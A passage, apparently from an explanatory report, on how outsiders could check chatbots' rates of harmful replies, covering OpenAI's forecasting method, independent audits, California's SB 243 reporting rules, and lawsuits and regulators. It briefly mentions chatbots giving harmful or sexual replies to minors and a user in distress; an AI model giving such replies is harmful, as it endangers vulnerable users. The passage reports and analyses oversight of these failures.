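An outsider could use a method with that accuracy to help decide between Snap's two figures, which differ by a factor of 50, but not to distinguish Snap's 0.01 percent from Meta's 0.02 percent. Estimates were much less accurate for six kinds of misbehaviour linked to tool use and longer tasks, which are rare in the old WildChat conversations.

Outsiders would probably do somewhat worse than Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI and could run the models with all the company's safeguards. The method's accuracy is known only because OpenAI compared the results with its private data. Nobody has published a similar comparison for Snap's or Meta's chatbots, whose users may differ more from WildChat's.

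OpenAI has made its forecasts somewhat easier to check by registering them publicly. It registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the release in March 2026 and revised them in April, before its researchers looked at the results. Outsiders can see what OpenAI predicted and when, but they still have to trust the observed rates, which come from its own logs and graders. OpenAI says it has started using the method in its pre-release safety reviews, but this is voluntary and gives outsiders no right to inspect the data.

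An independent auditor could check a company's rate of harmful replies using a sample of conversations. The auditor would need to draw the sample and have its own reviewers judge the replies. Otherwise, the company could choose favourable conversations. Someone would first have to remove personal details, which is difficult when people discuss their health or their families.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, does not require such an audit, though Built In reports that earlier drafts included mandatory third-party audits. The governor signed the law in October 2025, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) calls it the first comprehensive state law on such chatbots. The law covers systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet a user's social needs, with several exemptions, according to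 the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Snap's My AI and Meta's characters seem to fit that description, but companies might dispute whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT does.

Operators' first annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention are not due until 1 July 2027, so the law had produced no data by December 2026. According to the Daily Journal, each report must describe the operator's procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and give the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports.

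The law does not require operators to report how often their chatbots give harmful replies, or how many users expressed suicidal thoughts. A count of referrals has the same weakness as OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times. If an operator's referrals doubled in a year, its chatbot might have become better at recognising distress, or it might have twice as many users. The reports also won't cover sexual replies to minors, the subject of the dispute over Meta's 0.02 percent.

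Regulators and courts can demand more. Ofcom can require X to hand over information about Grok, although it had published no failure rates by October 2026. New Mexico's lawsuit brought Meta's internal red-teaming results into open court. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Such a suit could force an operator to produce its records of one user's conversations, but a court would have less reason to order a random sample of all users' conversations, which an auditor would need to check the company's rate.
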